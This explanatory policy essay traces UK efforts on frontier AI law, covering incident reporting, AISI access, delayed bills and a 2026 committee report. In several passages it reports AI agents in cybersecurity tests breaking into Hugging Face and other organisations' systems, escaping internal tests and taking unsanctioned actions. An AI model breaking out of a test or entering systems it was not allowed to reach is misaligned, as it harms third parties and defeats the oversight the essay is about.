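In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* begins its account on 16 July. No British law required OpenAI to tell the UK government about the break-in. Under CLTR's proposed reporting duty, what officials learned would have depended on how Parliament worded the duty.

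They might have learned nothing under a reporting duty limited to products on the market, because the agents were in an internal test. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal aimed at American lawmakers, would cover only systems already released to the public. CLTR's observatory would probably have missed the break-in too, because it discards cases it classes as experiments and relies on users to post about the rest. Yet the agents had entered another company's real systems. It would make more sense for the duty to depend on what an AI system did than on whether its developer had released it. The law would also have to cover incidents abroad, because both companies are American.

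If a reporting law has the right scope, its deadline determines how soon officials must be told about an incident. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider too slow for an emergency, when officials may need information within hours or even minutes. A company may not know much that early, so the first notice could be a few lines, with a full report to follow.

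Even a brief notice could have been useful, because other developers were having similar trouble. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* recounts that Anthropic's system had entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta announced a similar case. An authority that had heard from OpenAI in mid-July could have asked the other companies to check their records straight away. It could also have looked for common causes, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* did in August using public accounts of the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents.

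AISI was on that list because its own agents had taken unsanctioned actions during routine cyber testing. It published a detailed technical report, which Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praised along with the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' disclosures are evidence that they will report some incidents even when the law doesn't force them to. But a break-in at another company is hard to hide, since the victim may notice it.

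Incidents with no outside victim are easier to keep quiet. Newport reports that an OpenAI employee later admitted to incidents before the July attack in which the system veered off in troubling directions. These may have been the early warning that Shaffer Shane had in mind in his 2024 paper, and a duty to report only "serious" incidents could have left them out. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed an amendment that would have covered some near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations reporting cyber incidents would have had to state whether a new kind of AI failure was involved, even if they had prevented its effects (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

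Reporting every near miss would be a heavy burden. If members of the public can find 300 cases in a month, a developer searching its own records might find many times that number, and officials could not read them all. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a system in which mandatory reporting is only one part. The law could require companies to report serious incidents and new types of failure, and let them submit the rest voluntarily or as totals. The largest developers would have only modest extra work, since California, New York and the EU already require them to report some incidents. Britain could limit that work by accepting the same forms.

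It is harder to decide how confidential the reports should be. A report might describe an unfixed weakness that attackers could use, or give a victim's lawyers the evidence they need. Companies would write more candidly if the full report went to the government in confidence and the public received a summary later. The public would then have to trust officials to publish enough, even when the incident embarrassed the government.

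The emergency powers CLTR proposes would have made less difference in July than the duty to report. Cutting off British users would not have stopped an unreleased system on OpenAI's computers, and an order to halt a test in America would have been hard to enforce from London. The power to demand information would have been more useful, because officials could have asked what the agents had reached and whether any British organisation was at risk. The companies took the main precautions themselves. Anthropic stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems, and OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, over fears that hackers would use it.

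## The case against waiting, and what ministers did

When Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson wrote for CLTR in February 2024, the Conservative government accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but had set broad conditions for acting. Whittlestone and colleagues replied that there would never be a perfect time. Information about AI's capabilities and possible harms would always be incomplete, so ministers had to find ways to act anyway. They also expected a law to take several years to make, even if work began at once, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious would not have a law until several years later.

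The government had published a list of policy questions to settle before legislating. Whittlestone and colleagues thought the questions were good but that nobody would ever fully answer most of them. They wanted ministers to say what a "good enough" answer would look like, and which questions the government had to resolve before committing to a law. Officials would work out many of the details during drafting anyway.

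How precise a threshold needs to be probably depends on the duty it triggers. If Parliament only requires companies to report large training runs, a badly chosen threshold means a few of them file unnecessary reports. If it bans the release of models above the same threshold, the mistake could keep a harmless product off the market. This is a reason to start with reporting, where an approximate threshold is good enough.

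Whittlestone and colleagues also wanted a public roadmap with deadlines for the government to publish its thinking and for outsiders to comment on it. Ministers would explain how and when they would check whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. They modelled the proposal on a series of American fact sheets that listed each promised action with the department responsible and a date.

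Someone in government also had to be accountable for the roadmap. CLTR suggested a "three lines" model, which separates the people responsible for a risk from those who oversee them and those who audit the whole system. For example, one team might be responsible for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, while another checks that team's work. In early 2024, Whittlestone and colleagues could not tell from outside government how AISI and the Central AI Risk Function would fit into this model.

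Their last recommendation was to avoid holding everything back for one comprehensive bill. Where the need was already clear, as they thought it was for reporting and model access, ministers could consider using existing powers or secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an Act already in force). The United States had just used an old defence law to make AI companies report to the government, but President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. Rules made under old powers can be revoked quickly, which is an argument for following them with an Act.

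### Reasons to go slowly

Whittlestone and colleagues acknowledged two worries behind the government's caution: that early rules might soon be out of date, and that they might hold back innovation.

The first worry looks more reasonable in hindsight. An Act drafted in 2024 would probably have concentrated on training runs and public releases, and could have failed to cover internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. But a duty to tell the government about serious incidents doesn't depend much on how the technology works, so it should stay useful for longer than a rule prescribing a particular safety test, which might need replacing within a year.

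Waiting has not settled the underlying disagreements either. Officials learned a great deal between 2024 and 2026 from AISI's tests and from real incidents, but Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, reports continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

On innovation, there is some evidence about how regulation affects access to new models. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Smith (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction.

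Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU has one, along with many other rules that affect technology companies. Even if the AI Act caused the entire four-point difference, that would be a small effect for a law much broader than the one Labour promised. But the percentages count every release equally, and a month's delay to the best tool for finding security flaws could matter more than losing several minor products. Smith's example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaw came to light in October 2026 with the help of OpenAI's tools.

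Whittlestone and colleagues thought delay could also damage innovation, because businesses would not know what rules to expect. They warned that other countries would increasingly set the rules. To balance these concerns, they proposed a narrow law on the most capable systems. They did not estimate how much investment Britain was losing to uncertainty, and their argument works best if the law makes the rules clear. A vague Act that leaves every important number to later regulations could prolong the uncertainty.

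### How the bill slipped

Labour first planned a short bill after the 2024 election. The Guardian later reported that the bill would have focused on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and required companies to give them to AISI for testing. That would have turned the general promises of 2024 into something close to the legal right of access that CLTR requested.

The government still intended to legislate when it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. The plan was mainly about growth, and recommendation 23 called for ministers to "continue to support and grow" AISI and expand its research, but not for a law. In its official response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK Government said DSIT would "consult on proposed legislation" to protect the country from "critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models".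 It also said it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body".

The proposed law was now also meant to provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". The recommendations on sector regulators also favoured growth. One would require every regulator to publish an annual report on how it had enabled AI innovation, and ministers agreed to request such reports from regulators with significant AI activities.

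In its reply on AISI, the government named DSIT as the department responsible for the consultation and gave spring 2025 as the delivery date. No consultation on the bill appeared that spring.

Ministers originally meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it until at least the summer while they tried to align with the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

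The January 2025 response came fairly close to the roadmap CLTR had requested in February 2024, with a consultation, a responsible department and a date, but it still failed. A published deadline makes a government's delay easier to see, but nobody can use it to force the government to deliver. This comparison is not evidence of how CLTR or Shaffer Shane reacted to these events.

The June decision went against the advice to act first where the need was clear. AI companies and the creative industries were bitterly divided over copyright, which had little to do with whether AISI could test a dangerous model. Once both were in the same bill, the safety provisions had to wait for an agreement on copyright. Ministers may have had a good parliamentary reason for combining them, since time for legislation is limited and peers might have tried to add copyright to any AI bill, but the short bill would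 have been easier to finish.

CLTR kept writing in support of the promised law after these delays, and published its preparedness report in September 2025. The King's Speech opened a new session of Parliament in 2026, but by November the UK still did "not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", in the words of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

### Pressure for a different bill

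By September 2026, much of the pressure on the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was for laws very different from the one Labour had promised. More than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

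The ban was the work of Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee called for a broad AI bill. In its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026), Sobel argued for protections covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce them. Such a law would cover far more than a handful of developers and take longer to write. Whittlestone and colleagues had warned in 2024 against waiting for a fully comprehensive bill.

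The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an event at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his argument that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

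John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A copyright owner may sue a developer that trains a model on their work without permission, but that is different from a ban on training. British copyright law also does little about models trained elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim over training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. Most of the models that AISI worries about come from abroad, and copyright law gives AISI no right to test them.

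### The measures of 12 October 2026

In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) set out what the government would do instead. He said that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. CLTR's case for binding duties starts from much the same premise, but none of the measures he announced that day placed a duty on a developer.

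The most concrete measure was an expansion of the government's own use of AI for cyber defence. In two pilots, officials had used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of computer code, across 18 departments. Narayan also announced work on several other problems:

- how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, which officials would plan with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre
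- how organisations could identify and report near misses, possibly under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill
- how outsiders could verify what companies say about the way they develop and run their models, perhaps using British expertise in hardware.

The planning for AI agents partly overlaps with CLTR's 2025 report but leaves out the emergency powers. Near-miss reporting was a bigger advance on earlier policy, though ministers were only considering it then.

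Narayan's account of AISI's work shows how much effort voluntary access can take. Ministers and officials had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The talks succeeded, and AISI was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

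This supports CLTR's warning that voluntary agreements may not last, since secure access would not have taken weeks of diplomacy to keep. But it also suggests a limit to what a British law could fix. If the US government has a say in whether American companies share unreleased models with a foreign institute, Britain would still have to negotiate with Washington even with a legal right of access.

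The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan as promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He told companies that could not control a system's risks, "do not release the system", though at that point this was only a request.

CLTR had earlier asked who was in charge. That was now clearer at the top, where Lord Vallance chaired an AI Taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister. Below that, responsibility was spread across the Cabinet Office (which issued the statement), the digital and culture department, and the security agencies. Narayan described the measures as first steps and promised more in the "weeks and months ahead", but did not make the dated commitments that Whittlestone and colleagues had asked for.

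### The AI clause in the cyber bill

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The amendment was meant to help government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

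Smith describes a much more powerful clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Both accounts could be right, because investigating an incident properly may require access to the company and its model. How far ministers go would depend on the regulations they make later.

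According to Smith, the bill would cover a foreign developer through its customers. If a water company used an American model to help run its treatment plants, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could make demands of it. The same might apply if the company had built its own tool on a model that anyone can download.

This clause regulates frontier AI rather indirectly, because its coverage depends on where a model is used, much as in the existing sector-by-sector approach. The promised frontier AI bill would have started from the model's capabilities. Under the clause, a developer could have the most dangerous model in the world and stay outside the scheme if no essential service relied on it, while a less capable model might be covered because a hospital used it.

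The amendment is nonetheless the nearest thing in the government's programme to CLTR's last recommendation from February 2024. Ministers used a bill already before Parliament, dealt with one area of risk and left the details to secondary legislation. However, CLTR had suggested looking at existing powers, while the amendment would create new ones.

Smith's best objection is that Parliament would have too little time to scrutinise the clause. The government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Parliament can usually accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it, so MPs would struggle to narrow a hastily passed power later. This drawback is inherent in CLTR's faster route. A short frontier AI bill introduced in 2024 would have given Parliament longer to consider similar powers.

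### A global code through the G20

Breese reports that Burnham told the Labour conference Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to put AI "centre stage", and would follow this with a "new global code". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but stresses that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

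The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because both countries belong to it. An agreement that included them would do more than any British law could, and companies would have less reason to avoid Britain if the same rules applied elsewhere. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the code or block it.

A global code would not remove the need for a domestic law either. G20 agreements do not bind companies, and each government would have to decide how to enforce the code. If it called for testing before release, AISI would still need a legal right to test. Britain could legislate before the negotiations finish, which would also show other governments what it was asking them to adopt.

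One argument for waiting is that a British law passed in early 2027 might conflict with whatever the G20 agreed later that year, and ministers could have to amend it almost immediately. This risk is greater for detailed safety standards than for reporting duties, which any agreement would probably need.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted domestic and international action together. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the first in a series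 of reports, on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as the work of the opposition.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats safety as a condition for growth. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output, and argues that this growth depends on businesses and the public trusting AI enough to use it. This is a useful answer to ministers who see regulation mainly as a cost, but the estimates do not show how much of the added output would be lost without new laws.

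The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. The table compares them with CLTR's requests. The comparison is not the committee's own.

| Gap identified by the committee | Closest CLTR request |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Government-led best practice (2024), but no definition of acceptable harm |
| Legal powers for access to models | A legal basis for AISI's access (2024) |
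| Independent verification of safety claims | More outside access and transparency (2024) |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Reporting of large training runs (2024) |
| Safety evidence before release | Regular updates on risk assessment (2024) |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A duty to report serious incidents (2025) |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Powers to restrict access in an emergency (2025) |
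| Safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | A request to work through the trade-offs of release rules (2024) |
| Liability and redress | None in the February 2024 post |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None in the February 2024 post |

The overlap is closest on model access and incident reporting. The committee went much further on internal use, which is understandable after a summer in which agents escaped from companies' own tests. Officials could know that a training run has taken place without knowing whether the company can contain the resulting model. Whistleblower protection could help, because an employee may know about a failure long before AISI or the public does.

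The committee did not think any single law would close all ten gaps, so it proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for using models to cause harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious domestic measure. It could cover dangers that Parliament had not thought of, so it might stay useful for longer, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they had complied. Specific reporting duties would be clearer to companies but more likely to miss new dangers.

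The committee wanted to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies, but did not think this cooperation could guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee argued that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

The committee also asked the government for a clear strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. Thirty-three months earlier, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson had asked a previous government for a roadmap to legislation.
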